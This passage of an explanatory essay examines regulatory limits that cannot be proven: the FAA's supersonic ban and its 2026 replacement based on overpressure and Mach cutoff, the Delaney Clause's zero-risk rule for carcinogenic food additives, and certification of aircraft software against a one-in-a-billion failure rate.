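Opponents in Congress had several reasons besides the boom. The government had already spent close to a billion dollars, and critics doubted that airlines would buy enough aircraft to repay it. The engines would have been very loud at takeoff. Scientists had also begun to warn that exhaust from a large fleet could thin the ozone layer and cause more skin cancer. Several of these objections would have applied even if the airliner flew supersonically only over the ocean, as its supporters by then expected. The expected ban probably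 weakened the economic case by removing routes between American cities. But the vote was close enough that any of the objections might have decided it, so the result cannot be attributed to the boom alone.

### Why the FAA limited speed

The FAA adopted the ban in March 1973, and it took effect on April 27. Some companies had asked to be allowed to make "acceptable" booms, but the FAA replied in the Federal Register that there was no basis for setting an acceptable limit on overpressure. None of the companies had offered evidence for a particular limit, shown that they could control the pressure at the ground, or even shown that overpressure was the right measure of annoyance.

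A limit on boom strength would also have been hard to enforce, because pilots had no instrument that showed how strong a boom was on the ground. Every supersonic aircraft has a Machmeter, so a limit of Mach 1 gave both the crew and the FAA a clear sign of a violation. The FAA therefore limited speed, although its aim was to keep booms away from people.

The FAA put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to fly, as ELR's *FAA Promulgates Strict New Sonic Boom Regulation* (1973) observed. Seven years later, the Supreme Court's lead opinion in the benzene case put the burden on the regulator instead. If the FAA had needed to prove that a boom of 1 pound caused significant harm, it might well have failed, since most people in Oklahoma City said they could live with stronger booms.

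Some commenters wanted a ban with no exceptions. The FAA refused because it did not think concern for the environment justified abandoning the technology, and it allowed test flights in designated areas. One commenter warned that nobody would finance a small supersonic aircraft without knowing what kind of sonic boom would be legal. The FAA answered that investors, not the public, should bear this risk.

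The commenter was right about the difficulty, because the FAA had set no numerical noise limit, so a company could spend heavily on a quieter aircraft that would still be illegal. By contrast, when Congress set numerical limits for car exhaust in 1970, engineers at least knew what they had to achieve. In the 53 years after the ban, the FAA authorized supersonic test flights only four times, in 2003, 2010, 2024 and 2026. That could be because the ban discouraged research, but also because there was little demand for supersonic aircraft.

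### Concorde under the ban

Concorde entered service in January 1976 and flew until 2003. It began flying to Washington in May 1976 and to New York in late 1977, crossing the Atlantic at Mach 2 and slowing down before it reached land. People on the coast still heard fainter "secondary" booms from flights out at sea, because part of a boom can travel upward, bend back in the upper atmosphere and come down far from the aircraft. In 1978 the FAA ruled that aircraft flying to or from American airports could not cause booms that reached the shore.

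In the same year the FAA relaxed another requirement for Concorde. New subsonic airliners had to meet strict limits on noise at takeoff and landing. Concorde could not meet them, and the FAA judged that making it do so was neither practicable nor economically reasonable. The FAA applied an older, looser limit to other supersonic airliners, but exempted Concordes that had flown before 1980 even from that. Very few Concordes existed, so the exemption exposed the public to much less noise than the same exemption for a large fleet would have.

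Concorde had little advantage over ordinary jets on routes over land. In 1979 and 1980 the American airline Braniff flew it between Washington and Dallas at just under Mach 1. The trip took nearly as long as on an ordinary jet, many seats were empty, and Braniff ended the service after about 16 months.

Airlines had once taken options on more than 70 Concordes, but only British Airways and Air France ever flew their own, 14 aircraft in all. NASA writes that bans in the United States and elsewhere greatly limited what Concorde could earn, though it also attributes the aircraft's end to a fatal crash in 2000 and other economic and environmental problems. NASA has an interest in this argument, since it is developing a quiet supersonic aircraft and wants the ban replaced, but the point about revenue is hard to dispute. Concorde could not fly nonstop across the Pacific, and without routes over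 land it had few profitable markets besides the North Atlantic.

The timing of the cancellations complicates the claim that the ban destroyed Concorde's sales. Pan American and TWA gave up their options on January 31, 1973, two months before the FAA issued the final rule. Pan American cited the plane's short range, small payload and high operating costs. The airlines had known about the proposed ban for almost three years, so it may have influenced them, but Concorde also burned roughly as much fuel across the Atlantic with about 100 passengers as a jumbo jet did with 400. Oil prices then rose steeply at the end of 1973.

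The Soviet Union offers a rough comparison because it let its Tupolev Tu-144 fly supersonically over land. From November 1977 the aircraft carried passengers about 2,000 miles from Moscow to Alma-Ata, in what is now Kazakhstan, but the service ended after seven months and 55 passenger flights. Permission to fly over land was not enough to make the Tu-144 succeed. But the aircraft was unreliable and burned even more fuel than Concorde, so its failure does not show that a better one would have failed on American routes.

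In *50 years supersonic ban* (2023), the economist Eli Dourado calls the American rule one of history's most destructive acts of "industrial vandalism". He listened to simulated booms at a NASA laboratory and thought that even the loudest was not a big deal. This is weak evidence, because he had come to hear booms, unlike a family whose house shakes eight times a day. The better argument against the rule is that it limited speed rather than noise, so it gave manufacturers no reason to build quieter supersonic aircraft.

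Because of the ban, no airline has carried passengers at supersonic speed across the United States, but supersonic travel continued over the ocean for three decades. Nobody built a successor to Concorde after 2003, even for the ocean routes that had always been legal. Interest had returned by 2021, before the rule changed, when United Airlines agreed to buy 15 supersonic airliners from Boom Supersonic, a Colorado company. The ban probably made a successor to Concorde much less attractive, but high costs might have prevented one anyway.

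### A limit on pressure instead of speed

On June 6, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14304, which directed the FAA to repeal the ban and set a temporary noise standard. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a proposed rule on June 30, 2026, as Rowe reported in *Duffy proposes rule for manufacturers to make civil supersonic aircraft* (2026). The rule would let civil aircraft exceed Mach 1 over the United States if the overpressure at the ground stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot. Operators would first have to show the FAA that their aircraft can stay within this limit and that they have a reliable way to do so on ordinary flights, but they would not need approval for each flight.

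The limit is about a tenth of the typical boom in the first weeks at Oklahoma City and about one-eighteenth of Concorde's. The FAA did not derive it from a survey of what people find tolerable. It combined two sets of measurements:

- NASA had flown aircraft in conditions that bent the boom back up before it reached the ground. What remained was a low rumble, about as loud as background street noise.
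- In 1980 a government laboratory had published recordings of Concorde's secondary booms in New England, which it matched to flights using airline schedules and radar.

From these data the FAA set the limit at 0.11 pounds, the point at which only the rumble and secondary booms too faint to hear were left. This avoided the question of what level of boom people could tolerate. More than 60 years after Oklahoma City, the FAA gave the familiar reason that there were not enough data to answer that question and set a higher limit.

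### How a boom can miss the ground

A supersonic aircraft can meet the limit because sound bends when air temperature changes with height. The aircraft's shock waves travel down from cold air into warmer air, where sound moves faster. The lower part of each wave then moves faster than the upper part, which turns the wave toward the horizontal and, if the effect is strong enough, back up. Flying so that the waves turn back up is called Mach cutoff.

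Its speed limit follows from a short calculation. In still air, let *V* be the aircraft's speed and *c* the speed of sound at some height. The direction in which the wave travels makes an angle θ with the horizontal, where

cos θ = *c* ÷ *V*

The wave keeps pace with the aircraft, so *V* stays the same on the way down while *c* rises. When *c* equals *V*, cos θ is 1 and the wave is traveling horizontally, and below that height it cannot go. The boom therefore misses the ground if the aircraft flies more slowly than sound travels at the ground:

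highest Mach number = (speed of sound at the ground) ÷ (speed of sound at cruising height)

The speed of sound in dry air depends only on temperature and is proportional to the square root of the absolute temperature. In a standard atmosphere, the air is 15 degrees Celsius at the ground and about −56.5 at cruising height, so sound travels at about 761 mph at the ground and 660 mph at cruising height, a ratio of about 1.15. At Mach 1.1, the aircraft's shock wave would turn back upward roughly 13,000 feet above sea level. At Mach 1.15, it would come within about 800 feet of sea level, which leaves little room for error.

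Wind at cruising height changes the aircraft's speed over the ground, so a tailwind lowers the permitted Mach number and a headwind raises it.

| Conditions (no wind at the ground) | Highest Mach number without a boom at the ground |
|---|---|
| 15°C at the ground, no wind | 1.15 |
| −10°C at the ground, no wind | 1.10 |
| 15°C at the ground, 60 mph tailwind at cruising height | 1.06 |
| 15°C at the ground, 60 mph headwind at cruising height | 1.24 |

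An aircraft flying at Mach cutoff can cover the ground no faster than sound travels at the surface, about 760 miles an hour on a mild day, whichever way it flies. At that speed, the 2,450 miles between New York and Los Angeles take about 3 hours and 15 minutes of cruising. An ordinary jet at Mach 0.85 needs about 4 hours and 55 minutes going west against a 60-mile-an-hour headwind, and just under 4 hours going east with the same wind behind it. Mach cutoff would therefore save about 1 hour and 40 minutes going west but only about 45 minutes going east.

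Concorde at Mach 2 would have made the crossing in less than two hours, but its boom would have reached the ground. For the boom to bend back upward first, the air at the ground would have had to be about 590 degrees Celsius. The proposal therefore allows slower supersonic flight over land but still prohibits the kind that the 1973 ban was written to stop. An aircraft built like Concorde could use Mach cutoff only by slowing to little more than half its cruising speed, at which its engines and wings would be inefficient.

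Boom Supersonic showed that Mach cutoff works with a small aircraft, its one-seat XB-1, in a test flight on February 10, 2025. BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) describes the XB-1 as the first independently developed jet to break the sound barrier. Boom plans an airliner that would fly at Mach 1.7 over water and up to about Mach 1.3 over land when conditions allow. By the calculation above, Mach cutoff at Mach 1.3 on a mild day would require a headwind of nearly 100 miles an hour.

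Keeping sonic booms from reaching the ground is much easier on a few test flights in well-measured air than on thousands of airline flights in changing weather. NASA's researchers measured the atmosphere near the aircraft, but an airline would have to rely on forecasts along a route of thousands of miles and on software that turns them into a maximum speed. A crew that obeyed the Machmeter could not make a boom by mistake under the old rule, whereas the new rule would allow a crew to follow its instructions exactly and still send a boom to the ground because the forecast was wrong.

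The proposal leaves several decisions about this open. The FAA expects early operators to prove compliance in test flights, but would accept computer models once it has enough data to validate them. It is also considering whether to review only how the operator demonstrates compliance, without imposing conditions on daily operations. Limiting the review in this way would be a mistake. The weather changed the booms over Oklahoma City so much that a successful demonstration proves little about a flight in different winds. The FAA also chose not to regulate "focus booms", the louder, brief booms that aircraft can produce when they accelerate or turn, because these affect a small area and careful planning can reduce them. People who live where aircraft regularly accelerate may still hear them often.

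### Aircraft with a quieter boom

The proposal could also be too strict. NASA and Lockheed Martin have built the X-59, a long, thin research aircraft whose shape keeps shock waves from merging. People on the ground should hear a soft thump, even at speeds well above the limit for Mach cutoff. If this design works on an airliner, flights over land could be almost twice as fast as they are now. But if the thump exceeds 0.11 pounds, the proposed rule would forbid the flights, even if few people minded the noise. The FAA says it needs more research before it can decide about such aircraft.

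NASA plans to fly the X-59 over several American communities and survey the residents, repeating the Oklahoma City study with a much gentler sound. The surveys may finally produce a limit based on what people accept, but someone will still have to decide how many annoyed people are too many, which is the difficulty Bain and Dunning raised. Tech Times' *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban* (2026) reports that by early June the X-59 had made 15 flights and reached Mach 0.95, and that the House of Representatives had passed a bill to end the ban. The international body that sets aviation standards does not expect to finish a noise standard for aircraft like the X-59 until 2031.

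The FAA consulted six manufacturers and two trade associations in August 2025, and they supported a gradual change from a speed limit to a performance standard. Aviation Today's *Global Aviation Round-Up from Aircraft Value Intelligence (AVN)* dates the proposal's publication to July 2, 2026, after which the public had 45 days to comment. The agency asked for evidence in favor of a limit other than 0.11 pounds. The only saving it could quantify was about $2.4 million in paperwork over five years. It had no data on the cost of Mach cutoff to airlines, and it did not estimate how often a failed forecast would let a boom reach the ground.

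The ban was still in the regulations in late July, according to eCFR. A final rule alone would not let airlines begin service, because the FAA has yet to set takeoff and landing noise limits for new supersonic airliners. The executive order gives it until June 6, 2027, to finish the permanent noise standards.

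## Zero-risk rules for cancer-causing food additives

In 1958, Congress required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a food additive was safe before selling it. It added a stricter rule for carcinogens, known as the Delaney Clause after its sponsor, Representative James Delaney of New York. Under the clause, the FDA may not treat an additive as safe "if it is found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". Congress set no acceptable level of cancer risk, just as the Federal Aviation Administration refused 15 years later to name an acceptable sonic boom, saying it had no basis for a number. Congress passed a nearly identical clause for colors in 1960 and another for residues of animal drugs in 1968.

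The clause takes no account of dose or benefit. If the FDA finds that an additive causes cancer in rats, it must refuse approval, even if people would eat far less of it than the rats did. In 1960, Arthur Flemming, the secretary of health, education and welfare, gave Congress the reason, which the D.C. Circuit quoted in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987). He said nobody could tell him how to set a safe dose for any carcinogen, so he had no basis for exercising discretion. He promised to ask Congress for that discretion if scientists ever found a way to set a safe dose.

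Merrill (1988), a former chief counsel of the FDA, points out in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause* that the rule's supporters initially expected it to affect few substances. Merrill cites a government scientist who in 1957 suspected only four direct additives, eight colors and three classes of contaminants of causing cancer. The law also excluded ingredients that experts generally recognized as safe, substances the government had approved before 1958, and pesticides on raw crops.

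### How better instruments tightened the rule

The clause sets no minimum amount, but inspectors could enforce it only against amounts they could measure. Until 1955, chemists usually reported a pesticide residue below 0.05 parts per million as zero. By 1979, detection limits were up to ten million times lower than in 1930, according to a government report that Merrill cites. FDA researchers who tested 120 foods between 1980 and 1982 found 60 chemicals, and the methods of 1955 would probably have missed 39 of them.

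A company could fall out of compliance without changing its product if tests became more sensitive. To make cattle grow faster, farmers gave them diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone known to cause cancer in animals. Before 1971, chemists found no DES in beef liver if farmers stopped feeding it 48 hours before slaughter. Using a new test, they then found some, and the FDA extended the waiting period to seven days. By mid-1972, inspectors were finding residues again. Researchers who put radioactive atoms in the drug could still detect it 120 days after implanting it in an animal.

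No instrument can prove that a food contains none of a substance. A kilogram of liver could contain about two trillion molecules of DES and still pass a test that detects one part per trillion.

Meanwhile toxicologists were finding more carcinogens. By the cosmetics industry's count, scientists knew of four human carcinogens in 1958 and 37 in 1978, along with more than 500 that caused cancer in animals. Some occurred naturally in ordinary foods.

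### Ways around zero

Congress made the first exception in 1962. The FDA had stopped approving new DES products after 1958, but companies with older approvals could keep selling theirs. To put new applicants on an equal footing with these companies, Congress allowed carcinogenic drugs and feed additives for livestock if "no residue" would be found in the meat, milk or eggs by a method the FDA had approved. Compliance now depended on a test result rather than the absence of the substance, so the FDA had to decide how sensitive the test must be.

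The FDA tried asking for the best practical detection method, but the best method kept changing. It then asked for a test that could detect two parts per billion of any drug, which did not account for some carcinogens being much more potent than others. In 1973 it proposed to start from an acceptable risk and calculate how sensitive the test had to be.

Suppose a drug makes up 10 parts per million of rats' diet and causes tumors in an extra one in ten rats. If risk is proportional to dose, a lifetime risk of one in a million corresponds to a dose 100,000 times smaller, or 0.1 parts per billion. The company must supply a test that can detect that concentration, and the FDA ignores anything the test misses. The FDA first proposed a limit of one in 100 million, which in this example would require a test for one part per trillion. In 1977 it changed the limit to one in a million, arguing that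 this would not significantly compromise public health. It adopted a final rule on this basis at the end of 1987.

Better instruments no longer tightened the requirement, because "no residue" now referred to a level of risk. The rule could still exclude a drug if no test was good enough. The FDA withdrew its approvals of DES for livestock in 1979, partly for that reason.

Cooper, in *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*, describes how such steps made the FDA more confident in calculating cancer risks. He was the FDA's chief counsel in the late 1970s, when the agency had to apply the law to plastic bottles. Traces of any container move into the drink. In 1977 the FDA suspended its approval of a bottle that Monsanto made from acrylonitrile, a suspected carcinogen, just before Coca-Cola was due to start using it. Monsanto redesigned the bottle, and chemists could no longer detect any acrylonitrile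 in the drink. Donald Kennedy, the FDA commissioner, ruled that the new bottle still counted as an additive, because tests of the old one implied that some acrylonitrile must still move into the drink.

No container could pass that standard. In *Monsanto v. Kennedy* (1979), the D.C. Circuit told the FDA to reconsider and said the agency could ignore amounts that clearly raised no health concern. But the court was interpreting the definition of "food additive", not the Delaney Clause, and the FDA had not formally found that acrylonitrile caused cancer.

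The FDA approved the bottle in 1984 on the different theory that the additive was the plastic as a whole and the carcinogen only a constituent of it. The agency had already used this theory to approve Green No. 5, a dye with a carcinogenic impurity, and the Sixth Circuit upheld that approval in *Scott v. Food and Drug Administration* (1984) because the dye itself had not caused cancer in tests. Those tests offer little reassurance, because the dye contained less than three parts per million of the impurity, probably too little for a feeding test of the whole dye to reveal any effect.

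None of these theories could exempt saccharin, an artificial sweetener that people ate directly. In April 1977, after a Canadian study found malignant tumors in male rats, the FDA proposed to ban it from food and drinks. The agency estimated the lifetime cancer risk at roughly one in 10,000. Consumers, manufacturers and doctors who treated diabetic children protested, and Congress blocked the ban for two years, then kept renewing the moratorium. Besides the Delaney Clause, the FDA relied on the general requirement that additives be safe, which it interpreted as also barring it from weighing an additive's benefits.

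In 2000 the government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens, because researchers had concluded that the rats' tumors arose in a way that did not apply to people. Congress could not have known this in 1977, when it protected saccharin because people wanted it.

### Courts enforce the clause

In August 1986 the FDA approved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for drugs and cosmetics used on the outside of the body. It acknowledged that both caused cancer in laboratory animals, but claimed an inherent power to ignore risks below one in a million. Government scientists put the lifetime risk to users at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red.

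The D.C. Circuit accepted these estimates and agreed that the risks were trivial. It noted that eating one peanut with the permitted level of a natural mold toxin every 250 days carries a one-in-a-million risk. It nevertheless ruled, "with some reluctance", that both approvals were illegal, because Congress had written a rule for carcinogens that applied automatically, although it had told the FDA to weigh exposure and other factors for every other hazard. Germany's constitutional court had refused to demand absolute certainty about the safety of reactors, but the American judges thought Congress could reasonably be this strict about dyes, which legislators considered dispensable.

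The FDA also argued that a dye with a trivial risk to people did not "induce cancer" in the legal sense. The court rejected this as the same argument in another form, and suggested that it might be time to ask Congress to change the law. The industry asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, but the Justice Department opposed the request in *Cosmetic, Toiletry and Fragrance Association v. Public Citizen* (1988), and the Supreme Court declined.

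The table shows how many cancers each estimated risk would mean if 240 million people, roughly the American population at the time, were exposed for life at the level used in the estimate.

| Substance or limit | Lifetime risk | Expected cancers | Legal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saccharin | 1 in 10,000 | 24,000 | Congress kept it on the market |
| FDA's limit for "no residue" | 1 in a million | 240 | Allowed in meat, milk and eggs |
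| Red No. 19 | 1 in 9 million | about 27 | Banned |
| Orange No. 17 | 1 in 19 billion | about 0.01 | Banned |

The law was harshest on the smallest risks. Still, the red dye's risk was small but not zero, since 27 cancers over a lifetime is about one every three years.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could allow a carcinogenic pesticide on raw tomatoes if the benefits outweighed the risks. But if processing concentrated the residue in tomato paste above the level allowed on the raw crop, the residue counted as a food additive and the Delaney Clause prohibited it. The National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987) called this conflict "the Delaney Paradox". According to GAO, the EPA announced in October 1988 that it would allow such residues if the cancer risk was negligible.

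The Ninth Circuit's *Les v. Reilly* (1992) struck down that policy in a case about four pesticides. The ruling also threatened their use on farms, because another EPA policy was to cancel a pesticide's approval for a raw crop if the agency could not approve the residue in processed food. A California official told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that growers used benomyl, one of the four, on about 40 crops that went to processors. A spokesman for the state's farm bureau thought farmers could probably find substitutes, but said they were nervous about which pesticides would be next.

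In 1996, Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act, which exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and required "a reasonable certainty" of no harm for both raw and processed food. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation*, the act did not repeal the clause, contrary to many reports, and the clause still covers other additives. The new standard relaxed the law for processed food but generally tightened it for raw food, where the EPA could no longer accept most cancer risks just because a pesticide was useful. The EPA also had to ensure that its limits protected infants and children.

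### The arguments over a zero rule

Supporters of a zero rule worry that officials with discretion will give in to pressure. The case of the two dyes suggests that they are right to worry. Merrill reports that a congressional committee found the FDA's commissioner and staff unwilling at first to approve the dyes on the ground that the risk was negligible. The White House budget office appears to have played a significant part in changing the decision. The Justice Department later reportedly insisted that the commissioner withdraw the finding that the dyes caused cancer. Under a flexible law, the approvals would probably have survived.

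But in practice a zero rule works best against products that few people would miss. It doesn't stop lobbyists from going to Congress, as they did over saccharin. The FDA also keeps its discretion over questions that come before the rule applies, such as whether a substance is an additive and whether a test was sound. Merrill suspects that the agency has been slower to call familiar ingredients carcinogens than new ones, and counts only four times by 1988 that it relied on the clause to refuse a substance.

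Supporters also distrust the risk estimates. If a feeding study uses 50 rats at each dose and none at a given dose develops a tumor, researchers can be 95 percent confident only that the risk at that dose is below about 6 percent. They therefore use large doses and extrapolate to the lower doses people receive. Going from a tumor rate of one in ten to a risk of one in 19 billion means extrapolating by a factor of nearly two billion, and nobody can check the result by observation. The reply is that the government's scientists chose assumptions more likely to overstate the risk than to understate it. Even if they had underestimated the orange dye's risk by a factor of 1,000, the true risk would still have been only one in 19 million.

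Opponents say the rule directs attention to the wrong dangers. The epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto linked nearly a third of cancers to diet, but no more than 1 percent to chemical additives, including pesticides. Flemming answered that because people cannot avoid some carcinogens, there is all the more reason not to add others deliberately. Small risks also add up. The D.C. Circuit observed that a person would need exposure to more than 2,000 chemicals, each with a one-in-a-million risk, to reach a hundredth of a smoker's risk. The court meant this to be reassuring, but 2,000 such chemicals would cause about 480,000 cancers among 240 million people. Limiting the risk from each chemical is therefore not enough without some limit on the total.

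The most serious objection is that a zero rule for one hazard can increase the overall danger. In the court's example, a company that cannot use a dye with a one-in-20-million cancer risk may switch to a dye with a one-in-10-million risk of some other toxic effect. Congress could prevent this by tightening the standard for other hazards, but a zero limit for all of them might leave very few dyes. Supporters can reply that many companies will find a safer substitute or leave out the color, and some will, but the clause gives them no reason to prefer the safer substitute.

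### Red No. 3

The FDA still has to apply the clause to colors and other additives. Red No. 3, a cherry-red dye used in candy and other foods, had been legal since 1907. In 1990 the FDA banned it from cosmetics and externally applied drugs because it had caused thyroid tumors in rats, but left its approvals for food and swallowed drugs in place. Consumer and health groups petitioned against the dye in 2022, and the FDA revoked the remaining approvals in January 2025.

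The FDA's *Color Additive Petition From Center for Science in the Public Interest* (2025) states that the dye Red No. 3 meets the ordinary standard of a reasonable certainty of no harm. Tumors appeared in male rats that ate large amounts of it, up to 4 percent of their diet, but not in female rats, mice, gerbils or dogs. The tumors seem to result from a hormonal change to which rodents are much more sensitive than people. The highest estimated human intake was about 1/140 of a dose that had no effect on the rats' thyroid hormones. But the FDA concluded that it had to revoke the approvals "as a matter of law" and could not consider whether good alternatives existed. Companies must stop using the dye in food by January 15, 2027, and in drugs taken by mouth a year later.

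On November 9, 2026, the FDA (2026) used the clause again to revoke its approval of methylene chloride, a solvent that causes cancer in laboratory animals, in inks for marking fruit and vegetables. It was responding to a petition from the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) and others. It also withdrew approval of three solvents for making certain food colors, but only because manufacturers had stopped using them. Zimmerman (2026) reports in *FDA revokes authorization of some chemicals used in food dye production* that consumer groups complain that technicalities still let carcinogens into the food supply.

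In a companion petition, EDF (2024) asked the FDA to end the use of methylene chloride and three other solvents in producing food itself. Coffee companies have used methylene chloride to remove caffeine. The FDA declined to ban that use in 1985 because it considered the risk negligible. The D.C. Circuit rejected the same reasoning for the two dyes in 1987.

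## Software requirements that no test could confirm

On an airliner, a failure that could cause a crash must be so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen during the service life of that type of aircraft, which means about one failure in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate how often a pump or a valve breaks from the records of thousands of similar parts. Software fails because its programmers handled some combination of inputs wrongly, not because it wears out, and nobody can list all of these combinations in advance. Since the 1980s regulators have approved airliners that depend on software, although no test could confirm that the software meets the limit.

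### Where one in a billion comes from

The number comes from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the current American guidance on aircraft systems, explains how British regulators arrived at it. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of those accidents to the aircraft's systems. All the catastrophic system failures together therefore had to stay below one in 10 million hours. Checking that total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

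10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA adopted the number in 1982 and still uses it as a guide to the meaning of the legal term "extremely improbable". A calculated probability up to three times higher can still pass. Under a separate rule, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

The limit is less strict than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that if every aircraft in a fleet of 1,000 carries a system that just meets the limit, there is about a 10 percent chance that the system will fail catastrophically at least once in 30 years. Each aircraft has many such systems, so the overall risk is higher.

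### Three billion hours without a failure

As with reactor accidents, a tester who runs a program for *n* hours without a failure can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n* per hour. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion per hour therefore takes about three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 34 years on 10,000 machines. If the program fails once, the test has to start again, because repairing the program changes what is being tested.

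Bayesian statistics, which starts from what the tester already believes, gives much the same answer. Littlewood and Strigini show that a tester with no prior opinion who sees *n* hours without a failure should give even odds that the program will run for another *n* hours without one. After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next hour is still about one in 1,000.

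A tester who already believes the program is reliable can claim more, but nearly all of the claim then comes from that belief. In the simplest version of the calculation, prior belief counts as hours of testing already done. A tester who has time for only 1,000 hours of testing, and wants to end with the equivalent of a billion, must start with a belief equivalent to 999,999,000 hours.

The past success of a company's methods gives only limited support for such confidence. If we again start with no opinion, and a method has succeeded in all of *n* earlier projects, the chance that it succeeds in the next one is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After ten successes, there is still a one in 12 chance that the next program falls short. It is also unclear how anyone could have known that the first ten had succeeded, since confirming each would have taken three billion hours.

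Finding and fixing errors improves a program more and more slowly, because the errors that cause frequent failures show up first. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analyze, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the reliability of a command and control program less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the errors each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli took the repair records of six experimental programs and projected them forward to the reliability needed for flight control. Finding just the last necessary error would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

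Testing can work for systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, 16 days of testing would be enough to confirm a limit ten times stricter than one failure in a billion hours. A flight control program receives at least ten inputs a second, so the same test would take more than a million years.

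*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. British nuclear guidelines from 1991 avoided impossible claims by forbidding anyone to assume that safety software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, a figure that about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure can support. But *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) reports that a British reactor proposed later needed a protection system that failed no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for an earlier reactor. In 1984, American regulators had already given up on proving that reactor shutdown systems met a much looser target.

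### Several programs instead of one

Engineers protect against broken hardware by installing spares, and they have tried the same with software. Three teams each write a program to the same specification, and the computer follows the majority. Suppose each program runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, Butler and Finelli calculate that two programs will fail in the same run about once in 100 million hours. Testing would then only need to confirm that each program fails no more than once in a million runs, which is much easier.

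Spare pumps in separate rooms may well fail independently, but programs written by teams that never communicate are less likely to, because programmers tend to find the same problems difficult. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, and each program fails on a random tenth of the hard inputs and no others. Each program then fails on one input in 10,000. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in 100 million. Instead, they fail together on one in 100,000, which is 1,000 times as often.

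In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than the assumption predicted. A later analysis of the same data did find that a majority vote of three versions was five to nine times as reliable as one version, according to Daniels and Tudor's *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022). That gain is useful, but reducing the failure rate from one in 100,000 hours to one in a billion requires a 10,000-fold improvement.

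Testing also cannot show that the programs in a particular set fail independently enough. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A tester who ran them for 100 years would probably never see two fail together. The tester might then assume independence and calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

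Engineers can prove mathematically that a program matches its specification, without waiting for failures. Australian researchers did this in 2009 for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. But as Littlewood and Strigini had warned, a proof covers a description of the program and its surroundings. The program can still fail if the specification is wrong or the hardware behaves differently from the description.

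Some engineers reject the statistics altogether. Daniels and Tudor argue that software failures are not random, so it makes little sense to give them a rate. They describe a program that mishandles February 29. If it started on March 1, 2016, it would run perfectly for 35,040 hours and then fail on February 29, 2020. A million copies that each ran for an hour during those four years would not reveal the error either. This is a good objection to treating all hours of testing as equal, but it makes the testing problem worse, since even three billion hours could miss an error if they did not include the conditions that trigger it.

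### Certifying the process

The aviation industry's software committee had planned to set numerical limits, but it left them out after concluding that no method it examined could reliably estimate how often errors would remain after checking. Its guidelines, DO-178, first appeared in 1982. They assign software a level based on the worst that could happen if it fails, and the level determines how much checking the developers must do.

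Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, describes how the 1992 version worked:

| Level | Worst result of a failure | Permitted rate per flight hour | Number of objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 66 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 65 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 57 |
| D | Minor | No calculation needed | 28 |

The objectives include reviewing the plans, tracing every requirement to the code that implements it, and testing. At the highest level, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can affect that decision's outcome. People outside the development team must do some of the checks.

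The rates in the table apply to failures of the aircraft's systems. The guidelines do not claim that software at a given level achieves the corresponding rate, and the 2011 version states that a level implies no failure rate. Rushby calls the relationship between levels and rates a conundrum, because all the objectives are about whether the code is correct. It is hard to see how one additional objective, even with more independent checking, could make software a hundred times less likely to fail.

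Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, discusses a possible answer from Bev Littlewood. Careful checking may not reveal how often a program fails, but it can raise the probability that the program has no dangerous errors at all. Suppose engineers are 99 percent sure that a program is free of them, and that if they are wrong it will fail once in 100,000 hours. The average failure rate is then

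0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷ per hour,

or 100 times the limit. But there is also a 99 percent chance that the fleet never has such a failure, which is close to what "extremely improbable" means in words. Early service then adds useful evidence. A faulty program would have only about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300,000 flight hours without failing, so if it does get through, the chance that it is faulty falls from 1 percent to about 0.05 percent. The passengers on those early flights bear most of the risk. The argument also needs a reason to believe the original 99 percent, and the checking process does not supply a number.

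Whether regulators relaxed the requirement depends on whether "requirement" means the limit or the proof that the limit is met. The limit of one in a billion is still in the guidance, and it applies to failures that software errors cause or contribute to. But the required proof changed. An applicant must calculate a failure rate for the hardware, but for the software it only has to show that it followed a process. It can therefore comply fully without anyone knowing whether the software meets the limit. Regulators allowed a new technology for which the old kind of proof was unavailable, but they did not weaken an existing test, because no earlier rule had required a proven failure rate for airline software.

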